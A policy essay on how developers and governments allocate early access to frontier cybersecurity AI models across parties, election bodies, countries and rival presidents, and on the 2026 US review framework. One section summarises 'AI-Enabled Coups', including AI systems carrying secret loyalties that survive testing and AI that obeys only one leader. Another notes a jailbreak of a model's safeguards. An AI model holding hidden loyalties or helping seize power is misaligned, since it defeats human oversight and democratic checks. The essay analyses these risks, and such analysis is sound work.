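Suppose a developer has one early-access place left 20 weeks before an election, and three applicants. Party A is in government and has a security team. Party B is new and has no security staff. The election office runs the voter register and the results website, and a supplier maintains the software.

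The ranking formula used for utilities might favour Party A because it could make most of its fixes, but the formula leaves out what happens to Party B. Suppose each party independently has a 20% chance of a damaging hack before the vote, and access would cut that to 10% for the party that gets it. If a specialist firm shared the place between the two, each party's risk would fall to 15%.

| Who gets the place | Chance that only Party A suffers a hack | Chance that only Party B does |
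|---|---|---|
| Neither party | 16% | 16% |
| Party A | 8% | 18% |
| A specialist serving both | 13% | 13% |

On these invented figures, if Party A gets the place, Party B is more than twice as likely as Party A to be the only victim. Sharing the place prevents just as many hacks on average and leaves the parties equally exposed. Sharing would prevent fewer hacks if the specialist were much less effective than Party A's own team, but the difference would probably be too small to justify leaving Party B more exposed.

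Of the two remaining applicants, the specialist and the election office, the office should normally get the place, because voters of both parties depend on it and have no other register. The developer should check that flaws can be fixed in time. If the vote is 20 weeks away and the office stops changing its software four weeks before it, 16 weeks remain, so work on a patch that takes six weeks must start within the first ten. The supplier has to take part in the application and commit to that schedule, because the office cannot fix the flaws without it.

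A partisan official may run the election office, as in many American states, so named career staff should hold the logins and the tool should work only on the office's own systems. Both parties should hear on the same day that the office has access, what it will examine and when the work will end. They should not see any flaws the office finds until the repairs are finished.

With only eight weeks left, the place should probably go to the specialist instead. The office would have four weeks before its freeze, too few for the six-week patch, and it could check its settings with models already on sale. The specialist could still secure both parties' accounts and websites in the time left, but should get the place only on condition that it starts with both parties in the same week.

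## Choosing among countries and contested governments

A developer can treat two political parties alike when both accept who governs between elections. Abroad, it will also get requests from governments that jail their opponents, and sometimes from two people who both claim to be president. Contested regimes are states where it is disputed who may lawfully govern, or where the government is dismantling the limits on its own power. Even help with a power grid can strengthen one side in these states. So far, developers have mostly avoided the problem by working in rich countries allied with the United States.

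### Where developers already draw the line

Anthropic does not offer its products in some regions. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended that ban to companies whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those regions. The announcement names only China, but The Decoder reported that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

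Anthropic's main reason is that the law in such places can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff prefer. The announcement also gives commercial and strategic reasons, such as stopping these companies from using Claude to train competing models. It says that AI should advance both democratic interests and the strategic interests of the United States and its allies. Both aims lead to the same policy on China, but they could conflict if an ally stopped being a democracy.

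Ownership is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't show who would suffer in an attack. China's State Grid owns most of CPFL Energia, one of Brazil's largest electricity distributors. Anthropic's rule therefore appears to exclude CPFL, although an attack on it would black out Brazilian homes. State Grid also owns 40% of the company that runs the Philippine transmission network, which is below the rule's threshold, but Anthropic could still decide that China controls the company. A developer could refuse to give utilities like these logins but let an independent local firm use the model to check their settings and remote access. This would reveal little about anyone else's systems.

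OpenAI said in April that it would expand its trusted-access scheme over time with "trusted democratic allies and partners". It did not define the phrase, and a country can be an ally without being a democracy. Turkey, for example, belongs to NATO, but V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates governments, classes it as an electoral autocracy. This means that it holds multiparty elections, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic.

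### Who got access in 2026

The best public guide to Anthropic's choices is the list of countries that the Financial Times reported after Glasswing's June expansion. Business Today (2026) repeats fourteen of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India are high-income countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an American rule on AI exports from January 2025 that gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. Anthropic's list looks a lot like that group, which included all of the fourteen except India and Switzerland. The next administration withdrew the rule before most of it took effect.

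| Place | Reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI tested Mythos Preview by April |
| European Union | Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had OpenAI's latest models, and got Mythos 5 in September |
| India | Fewer than ten organisations joined Glasswing in June |
| Thirteen other named countries | Some organisations joined Glasswing in June |
| Africa and Latin America | No country among those named in June |
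| China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Anthropic excludes them, and companies they control |

The list shows only where recipients are based, and their work can also protect people elsewhere. A Swedish or Korean equipment maker's patch also helps its customers in Kenya and Peru. But a hospital in Kenya or Peru would still lack help with its own settings and locally written software, and its government would have no say in what the maker fixed first. Even a country on the list may have very little access. Asia Insurance Post reported that India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had fewer than ten recipients, including both government and private bodies.

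ENISA's case shows how insecure an ally's access can be. The agency was reportedly part of the June expansion, but a US export order cut off its access that month, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). In September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). This was three months after the model's release to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026), about when the 12-week head start suggested earlier would have been ending. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which remained closed to the EU (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond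 test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

Poorer countries have had more basic problems. Until late September, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use even the ordinary Claude. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how they got around the block with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The block ended after the digital ministry approached Anthropic, and neither side disclosed what they discussed. An access rule that depends on a ministry's request works badly for people whose ministry doesn't ask or doesn't want them to have access.

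The block also did not prevent the misuse of Claude in conflicts in the region. Anthropic's September threat report included case studies of misuse involving the DRC, Kenya, Mali, Sudan and the Central African Republic, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). The culprits across the whole report ranged from state propaganda bodies to criminals. Some may have worked from outside the region, where the block would not affect them.

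### The sovereignty argument

According to the sovereignty argument, a state that needs a foreign company's model to defend its networks does not fully control its own defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but only firms in the United States and China make the best models, and those two governments can withdraw access within days, even from allies. The paper concludes that every other state is exposed, and becomes more so as the models improve.

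The paper borrows two ideas from the political scientists Farrell and Newman. A state at the centre of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). ENISA experienced the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect applies to any foreign cyber agency that uses an American model, because the developer's servers will process a description of unpatched weaknesses in the agency's country. Even if the agency trusts the developer, it may worry about what an American court or spy agency could demand from the company.

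Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Allies may likewise build their own AI models, or adopt Chinese open-weight ones, if a developer's government can cut off their access.

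But few states can copy the Galileo solution. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which would multiply it by between 32 and about 525 over five years. Two countries also control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Most states can instead run someone else's model on their own computers, share facilities with neighbours, train specialists, and negotiate guarantees of access. Open-weight models help, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but China could stop its companies from publishing new ones.

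*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies to influence, develop and deploy AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) favors joint action over relying on a superpower, since even a loyal ally may not get the best model in a crisis. The EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others already share information about AI risks through a loose network, which could also support cross-border response teams. Countries that negotiate together could ask for specific terms, such as 30 days' notice before access ends and permission to finish repairs already under way. A developer could promise not to cut them off for its own reasons, but it would still have to obey an order from its government.

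The argument has two limits. A state without a frontier model can still prevent many intrusions, because most exploit the same familiar weaknesses as the attacks on American utilities. Attackers also don't need such a model to cause a crisis. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government, years before Mythos existed.

The sovereignty argument is also limited because a government that invokes sovereignty may not use the resulting power to benefit its citizens. *Re-imagining Africa's sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*, published in Global Policy, describes ruling governments that reuse biometric data in manipulative election campaigns and make data deals without democratic oversight. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, concludes from research in Kenya that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes deepen dependence.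 Sovereignty is therefore a good reason to give foreign countries reliable protection, but a weaker reason to give the model to whichever ministry asks for it. It also doesn't determine which of two rival presidents speaks for the state.

### Why access can affect who rules

A cyber agency that searches government systems for flaws also learns about flaws in the phones, routers and email servers that the opposition uses. If the agency answers to a president who wants to stay in office illegally, it could use that knowledge to read opponents' messages or publish them before a vote. Even without any misuse of the model, the government gains an advantage if its ministries are well protected and the opposition is not, because any embarrassing leaks will mostly be about the opposition.

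The fullest account of the more extreme danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. It concerns AI more capable than people at most tasks that matter for gaining power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

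- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- The people who build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that survives testing and shows itself only after governments or armies rely on them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

Staged release deliberately creates a mild form of exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful systems among several groups that can check one another, along with rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties. This suggests that a developer giving an executive's security agency pre-release access should offer comparable protection to the courts, the legislature and the election authority at the same time.

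According to a 2026 online argument about Glasswing, the idea applied to models that already existed. On this argument, Mythos-class models shrink the group needed to seize power because a few people could disable important networks at a decisive moment without a large team of hackers. The group would not have to overpower the army if it could keep loyal units from responding until the takeover looked complete.

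The size of the group matters because each additional plotter could reveal the plot. Suppose each plotter independently has a 5% chance of informing the authorities. A plot of 100 people then has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 60% chance. But if ten of the 100 plotters were hackers and a model replaced nine of them, the chance of secrecy would rise only to about 0.9%, because the model would not replace any soldiers. The 2026 argument therefore depends on whether disrupting networks can replace most of the soldiers.

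| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A small group obtains a capable model | Outsiders used Mythos Preview in April, and people could download a comparable model by November | Has happened |
| The model takes over government networks with little human help | AISI's tests on simulated networks without human defenders | Plausible, but those tests do not settle it |
| The group times its attack for a political crisis | Hackers disrupted Ukraine's election commission days before the 2014 presidential vote | People have done it without such models |
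| The disruption keeps loyal forces from acting | No clear case | Speculative |
| The group keeps power afterwards | No case | Highly speculative |

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, offers some support for the fourth step. Singh treats a military coup as a coordination problem in which officers try to join whichever side they expect to win, which is why plotters so often seize broadcasters. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people to resist. The coup failed within a day. Plotters who could also have disabled private channels and phone networks might have done better. But a sudden blackout could alarm loyal officers and bring crowds into the streets, and someone would still have to occupy the buildings and give orders that others obey.

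Davidson and colleagues also consider the hacking of autonomous weapons, which could make up for a lack of soldiers. That danger arises only if armies rely on large numbers of these weapons and one group can take over or disable enough of them. For now, a developer has more reason to worry about surveillance and stolen elections than about a coup carried out mainly by software. The developer can guard against all three by not giving one political faction a tool that its rivals and overseers lack.

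### Three rules, and who would have to apply them

One possible rule is to favour defenders of democratic regimes. Applying this rule to whole countries is simple but harsh, because it gives priority to every agency of a democracy and none to a children's hospital in a dictatorship. The rule works better when applied to individual institutions, because an independent election commission deserves help even in a country that is only partly democratic.

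Someone has to decide which governments count as democratic. An American developer's staff will know some countries much better than others, and may judge their own government and its allies leniently. The decision gets harder if a government becomes less democratic later. Suppose an allied government receives access while its courts are independent, then dismisses the judges six months later. If the developer withdraws all access, the country's power plants lose protection because of something their engineers did not do. If it withdraws none, the government keeps access it received for being democratic. Refusing both the government and its opponents would favor the government, which still has its police and intelligence services.

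A developer can apply the principle "First, do no harm" without ranking countries, and it works well as a veto. A developer should not give a model to a security agency that will probably use it against journalists, however much good the agency also does.

But the rule does not settle what counts as harm. A refusal harms nobody compared with a world in which the applicant never had access, but it can do harm compared with a world without the model, because the developer has helped to create a danger and then withheld the means of preparing for it. The second comparison seems fairer when the developer plans to release the model widely soon, and less fair when the danger comes from other companies' models, though the developer could still prevent some of the damage. The same difficulty arises when an ally becomes less democratic, since ending its access may both stop spying and interrupt repairs.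 Each side in a power struggle will also describe whatever helps its rival as harm.

A narrower rule is never to allocate access in ways that predictably disadvantage defenders of democratic institutions. The developer applies this rule to each grant of access rather than judging a country's character. Before approving an agency, the developer lists the bodies that limit the government's power, such as the election authority, courts, legislature and independent press, and considers whether the model would make it easier for the agency to attack or watch them. If so, the developer has to change the terms, protect those bodies as well, or refuse access.

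This rule also applies to allies and to the developer's own country, so applying it doesn't require deciding when a backsliding government has stopped being a democracy. But it relies heavily on the word "predictably". An assessor who asks no questions can predict very little, so the developer should have to record what it checked. Somebody must also decide who counts as a defender of democratic institutions, because a president and the people protesting against the government may both claim to be defending them.

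The rule, as usually worded, is too easy to satisfy. It covers only the access a developer grants, so a developer could always comply by refusing everyone. But if an intelligence agency can already break into the election commission's systems, refusing both leaves the commission at a disadvantage that the developer could have reduced. The rule should also cover refusals whenever the developer knows of such a disadvantage and can safely reduce it.

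The last of the three rules is the best default, with "do no harm" as a veto on dangerous grants of access. Favouring democracies is mainly useful for choosing between otherwise similar applicants.

### Standards a developer could borrow

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the closest match for a company's position. They are not legally binding, but they apply to all companies. They distinguish between causing a human rights harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a customer. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help remedy the harm. A company that is only linked to it should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

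If a ministry secretly uses its defensive access to spy on candidates, the developer is at least linked to the abuse. If the developer ignored warnings or sent engineers to help, it contributed to the abuse. The principles have no specific rule about coups, but they cover stolen elections because the rights involved include the right to vote in genuine elections.

The principles also set out a process in which a company assesses possible harms, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. If it cannot address every harm at once, it starts with the most severe, or those that delay would make irreversible. A developer could follow this process now, but it would be little help in choosing between two deserving applicants, because the principles are mainly about avoiding harm.

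The EU's arms-export criteria are stricter about governments. A 2008 agreement requires member states to assess each export of military equipment against eight criteria. They must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment for internal repression, or if the export would worsen existing conflicts in the country. They also consider whether the buyer might pass the equipment on to someone else. These criteria suit applications from militaries, police forces and intelligence agencies, although the agreement does not cover a company's decision to give a hospital an AI model.

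EU governments also tell each other which sales they have refused. A government that wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years must first consult the government that refused it, and must explain its decision if it goes ahead. AI developers could use a similar procedure, subject to competition law, so that if Anthropic rejected an agency, OpenAI would know about the refusal and the reasons for it even if the agency changed its account.

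Governments that share criteria can still reach different decisions. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia while France continued them, although both had to apply the same eight EU criteria for arms exports. A developer should expect similar disagreements over hard cases, and should publish the reasons for its decisions as well as its criteria.

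Democracy indices look more objective, but they also rest on uncertain judgements. V-Dem asks several experts on each country to rate things such as how free its elections are, combines their answers statistically, and publishes a range of uncertainty around each score. On its electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, a country generally needs more than 0.5 to count as a democracy. If a country scores 0.52 with a range of 0.46 to 0.58, a developer that applies the cutoff mechanically will count it as a democracy, even though the range extends below 0.5.

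The scores also arrive late. V-Dem usually publishes its annual report in March, covering the previous calendar year. A coup in December would show up after about three months, and one in January after about fourteen. A 12-week period of early access could begin and end before the score changed.

V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy for several years, while the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a flawed democracy. India's government rejects such criticism from abroad. A developer that admitted only organisations from countries V-Dem classes as democracies would have excluded the Indian organisations that joined Glasswing in June, some of which presumably maintain software used in other countries. Researchers also disagree about global trends. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures,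 such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss much of what modern autocrats do. An index can therefore help a developer identify applications that need closer study, but it should not determine which ones are accepted.

A developer needs to write into the terms of access specific warning signs of democratic backsliding that it can observe within days. These might include a government postponing an election without legal authority, arresting election officials, defying a final court ruling or sending troops into parliament. If any of these happened, the developer would suspend access for the security services, while hospitals and utilities would keep theirs through an outside specialist.

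The suspension should be easy to reverse. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, and soldiers entered the parliament building. Parliament voted against the decree within hours, and he lifted it before morning. A rule like this would have suspended the security services' access that night, while South Korean phone and chip companies kept theirs. A review could have restored the security services' access once the constitutional bodies were clearly back in control.

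### A country with two presidents

In an invented country of 12 million people, the election commission announced that the challenger had narrowly beaten the president. A court made up of the president's appointees annulled the result and ordered a new vote in 20 weeks. The president has stayed in office, but the challenger says that his term has ended and that she is now the lawful president. Some foreign governments recognise him and others recognise her.

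The national cyber agency, the grid operator and the electoral commission apply for pre-release access. The agency reports to the president and monitors all government networks, including the commission's. The grid operator is state-owned but supplies everyone. The commission runs the voter register and the results system. The developer expects an equivalent open-weight model in about 17 weeks, three weeks before the vote.

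| Rule | Cyber agency | Grid operator | Election commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour defenders of democratic regimes | Yes if the president is lawful, no if he is not | Probably | Yes |
| First, do no harm | No, because it could attack the challenger | Yes, on its own systems | Yes, if only career staff use it |
| Avoid predictable disadvantage | No, unless the developer can prevent misuse and protect the other bodies | Yes, through an outside specialist | Yes, once the agency cannot watch its work |

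A developer that favours democratic governments has to decide who won a disputed election. The previous year's democracy index won't help, because it covers the period before the election and may well describe the country as democratic. Foreign recognition won't help either. In 2019 more than 50 governments recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president, but Nicolás Maduro kept control of the ministries and the electricity company. A developer that followed recognition would have dealt with Guaidó, who couldn't patch their systems.

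Under the other two rules, the developer doesn't have to decide who the lawful president is. Both rules lead it to refuse the agency a login because of what the agency could do to the commission and the challenger. The developer can still send the agency findings about flaws in the agency's own systems after the suppliers have fixed those flaws.

Giving the commission access is still risky because the president's staff might learn of each flaw it finds, through the agency's monitoring of the commission's network, before anyone repairs it. The specialist should therefore work on a separate copy of the voter register software, outside that network and without real voters' data. The candidates' teams should get the same notice as the two parties in the earlier example.

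Refusing all three would favour the president. His agency already has skilled staff and can see the commission's network. In 17 weeks the agency could download an equivalent model, and the commission would have three weeks to prepare for it. If the developer helped only the commission, the president would accuse the developer of working for the challenger. The developer can't prevent that accusation, but can answer it better if it has also offered both candidates the same protection for their accounts and websites.

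### Patching for every side, and what that leaves open

The developer can do at least part of the work without choosing a local recipient, by helping upstream suppliers (the makers of products that many others depend on) repair the software that all sides use. That includes the software in this country's phones, routers, email servers and industrial controllers. The agency, the commission, the grid operator and the challenger all receive the same updates, but nobody there receives the model, so the developer doesn't have to decide who the rightful president is.

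Much of Glasswing already works this way. Anthropic reported in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A developer concerned about contested countries could give some priority to products that are common there but get little attention from large American companies, such as older routers or regional suppliers' payroll systems.

However, suppliers' patches protect some bodies more than others. Suppose each body starts with 100 serious weaknesses, and suppliers fix 60% of those in shared products before the vote. The agency installs 90% of the fixes, the commission installs 60%, and the grid operator installs 25% because it can interrupt its systems only occasionally.

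| Body | Weaknesses in shared products | Repaired before the vote | Remaining, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | 70 | 38 | 62 |
| Election commission | 50 | 18 | 82 |
| Grid operator | 40 | 6 | 94 |

On these invented figures, the same offer repairs more than twice as many weaknesses at the president's agency as at the commission. If someone helped the commission install 90% of the fixes, it would repair 27 weaknesses instead of 18, which is still fewer than the agency. Users who are slow to install patches could even be worse off for a while once the patches are public. The developer and suppliers should therefore offer installation help along with the fixes, starting with bodies that have few staff. But opponents of the agency who install a patch also remove a flaw it could have used to spy on them, and the agency cannot exclude them from the fixes.

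Many weaknesses would remain after the suppliers had finished, because suppliers can't repair a voter register that a local contractor wrote, change a default password, or update equipment whose maker no longer supports it. Unlicensed copies of software may not receive updates. Fixing most of the grid operator's 94 remaining weaknesses would require engineers on site, and those engineers would need permission from managers whom the president can dismiss.

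The president can also interfere with the count without hacking anyone, by ordering the phone company to shut down mobile internet that night, demanding the commission's passwords, or arresting its staff. Paper tallies, posted at each polling station and photographed by observers, would at least preserve evidence of the result. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines showing that its candidate had won easily, but Maduro still began another term the following January.

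## Who should make the decision

Every criterion for choosing recipients leaves room for judgement, so who gets a model depends a good deal on who applies the criteria. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the recipients of Mythos Preview by itself. By July, according to press reports, the White House was taking over the approval of recipients for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models. Several people have proposed an independent body to make these decisions, but neither company's published rules provide for one.

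### The developer's case and the legitimacy objection

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, and can grant or end access quickly while the model runs on the developer's own servers. It can also act before any law exists. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners to give people time to study the risks, as the British defence think tank RUSI recalls in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic also didn't need anyone's permission to start Glasswing, and the first partners were working weeks before the public announcement.

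Critics object to that freedom. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator or government could have stopped Anthropic from generally releasing the model. People were relieved that Anthropic held it back, but the next company with such a model may prefer to sell it to everyone.

The objection would stand even if every developer chose wisely. A developer that admits one hospital and leaves out another exposes the second hospital's patients to more risk. Those patients never agreed to let a company rank them, cannot vote out its managers, and may have no other supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a cruder version of this point when he told Congress that Anthropic's head should not have "sole decision-making over what we do", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. He was complaining about limits on the Pentagon's own use of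 AI, but a water company without access could make a similar complaint.

A developer has a weaker claim to choose who gets a powerful model early than companies usually have to choose their customers. The people who wait may lose their water supply, and the developer's own product is part of the reason they need protection.

Developers also have commercial interests, which can influence who gets early access even if no one behaves badly. In the earlier ranking, which used invented figures, the top two candidates were so close that either had about an even chance of being the better choice. A developer could settle every such case in favour of whichever candidate is the bigger customer without breaking a rule or leaving evidence, and it could fill much of its list this way.

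### From an objection to an order

The White House first intervened in April, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120. It cited possible misuse and a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about adding recipients.

Security was a serious reason, since each new recipient adds some risk of a leak. Limited computing capacity is a poor basis for a government veto, because slow service would mainly hurt Anthropic and its customers. If officials were worried about service for government users, the government had its own interest in keeping the list short.

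Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June. Outsiders cannot tell how far the White House's objection had delayed or changed that list. On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the government a formal role in choosing recipients. A developer may choose to give the government access to its most capable cyber models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, and to select those partners together with the government. The order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing.

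Earlier drafts of the executive order went further. One would have made vetting before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. A later draft, from May, gave the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The length of the review matters because attackers keep working during it. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as recent tests suggest, a 30-day review uses up 14% to 25% of that time before any other defender can start. The 90 days in the May draft would have used up 42% to 74%. The review adds less delay if the developer would have spent part of the month on its own tests anyway.

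### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government turned to compulsion. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of the same model on general sale. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

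The government and Anthropic explained the directive differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, and that the company understood the real cause to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

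Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so one recipient's finding may have led to all the others losing access.

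More than a hundred technology and security executives, some from Anthropic's rival Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote in a letter that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit. One difficulty is that the government seems to have treated foreigners' use of the model as an export of outputs that the model might produce but had not yet produced. The government could instead have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had withdrawn the rule that would have created the right category.

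On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 100. The Commerce Department reportedly did not give its selection criteria (GovCon Wire), and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to require licences again (The State of AI). On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, DW reported. Fable 5 returned the next day.

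Even the approved American defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, a sixth of a twelve-week head start. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September. Whether or not the government's concern was justified, the order to cut access came before any public explanation of what was wrong, so defenders could not prepare for it.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it previewed the model to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and reports that the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

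OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but Semafor described the group as a list of government-approved partners. A government that is shown the list can object to a name on it. If its approval is required, it can also keep a name off without telling anybody.

In July CNBC reported that the government would now make these choices routinely. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would approve which organisations, including Glasswing and Daybreak partners, could join a model's early release. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (quoted by Quartz). CNBC's sources were anonymous, so the extent of the government's control remains uncertain. But after the events of June, a developer would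 have taken a risk by refusing a request from Washington.

### How the framework works now

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. By 13 October it had still not published the framework, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted. The order itself and the accounts of people briefed on the meetings suggest the following procedure:

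1. **Is the model covered?** A developer can ask the government. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified test of cyber skills. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open-weight models.

2. **The government's turn.** The developer may hand over a covered model for up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs who uses it. They have asked for versions as close to release as possible, which makes the review more accurate but leaves less time to change anything afterwards.

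3. **Choosing the partners.** The developer and the government select the other early recipients together. Nobody has published who qualifies or how to apply, and it is unclear whether a foreign government can.

An organisation that fails to get a place has little recourse. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a rejected hospital would have to find some other law to rely on. It might not know whom to ask for an explanation. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about how to get it.

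Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to a model under review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the people best placed to prepare the model for its first recipients could do little with it for a month.

The public has also lost a way to check the government's judgement. Officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

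Anthropic's joint reviews with the government appear to cover only its top tier, Specialized Access. So for now, Anthropic seems to share decisions about the most sensitive recipients with the government and to make most of the other decisions itself.

### How voluntary it is

A developer has reason to worry that refusing to cooperate could harm its other dealings with the government. Earlier in 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. In June, President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, but the government kept defending the label in court.

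Courts have ruled both ways on designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, but in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

There is no public evidence that officials used the designation to change a list of recipients, but it does show how a dispute can harm a company. RUSI argues that a company in Anthropic's position has little power to turn down a "voluntary" request. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden reach a similar but milder conclusion in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but they warn that developers who do so may be at a disadvantage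 in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves.

Critics including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (in *What Should Be Done*, 2026) now call the result licensing in all but name. That description seems fair for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had the model ready, held it back when the government asked, and launched it widely after the government agreed.

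### The government's claim, and its own interests

A government still has a strong claim to take part. Its intelligence agencies may know which networks a hostile state is preparing to attack. It can compare developers' choices and notice, for example, if Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted the same bank but missed the same water company. It can also direct help to small operators that a developer overlooks, and the June order lets CISA include covered models in that help where appropriate. Voters can also remove a government, at least where elections work.

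In a democracy, though, the authority to allocate a private company's product normally comes from a statute, with published rules and courts to enforce them. Winning an election does not by itself entitle a president to allocate the product however he likes. Just Security pointed out that the order invoked no statute that would have allowed compulsory licensing. In 2026 the government had a better democratic claim than Anthropic, but it told applicants no more than Anthropic had about how it was choosing.

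A government may also want the model for its own use. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, was reportedly using Mythos for defence and exploring its use in attacks. A 30-day exclusive review gives agencies time to find flaws in other companies' products before those companies can look for them. The order allows for rules on how the government may use a model during the review, but the rules are secret. A simple rule would require officials to report any flaw they find in someone else's software to its maker before the 30 days end.

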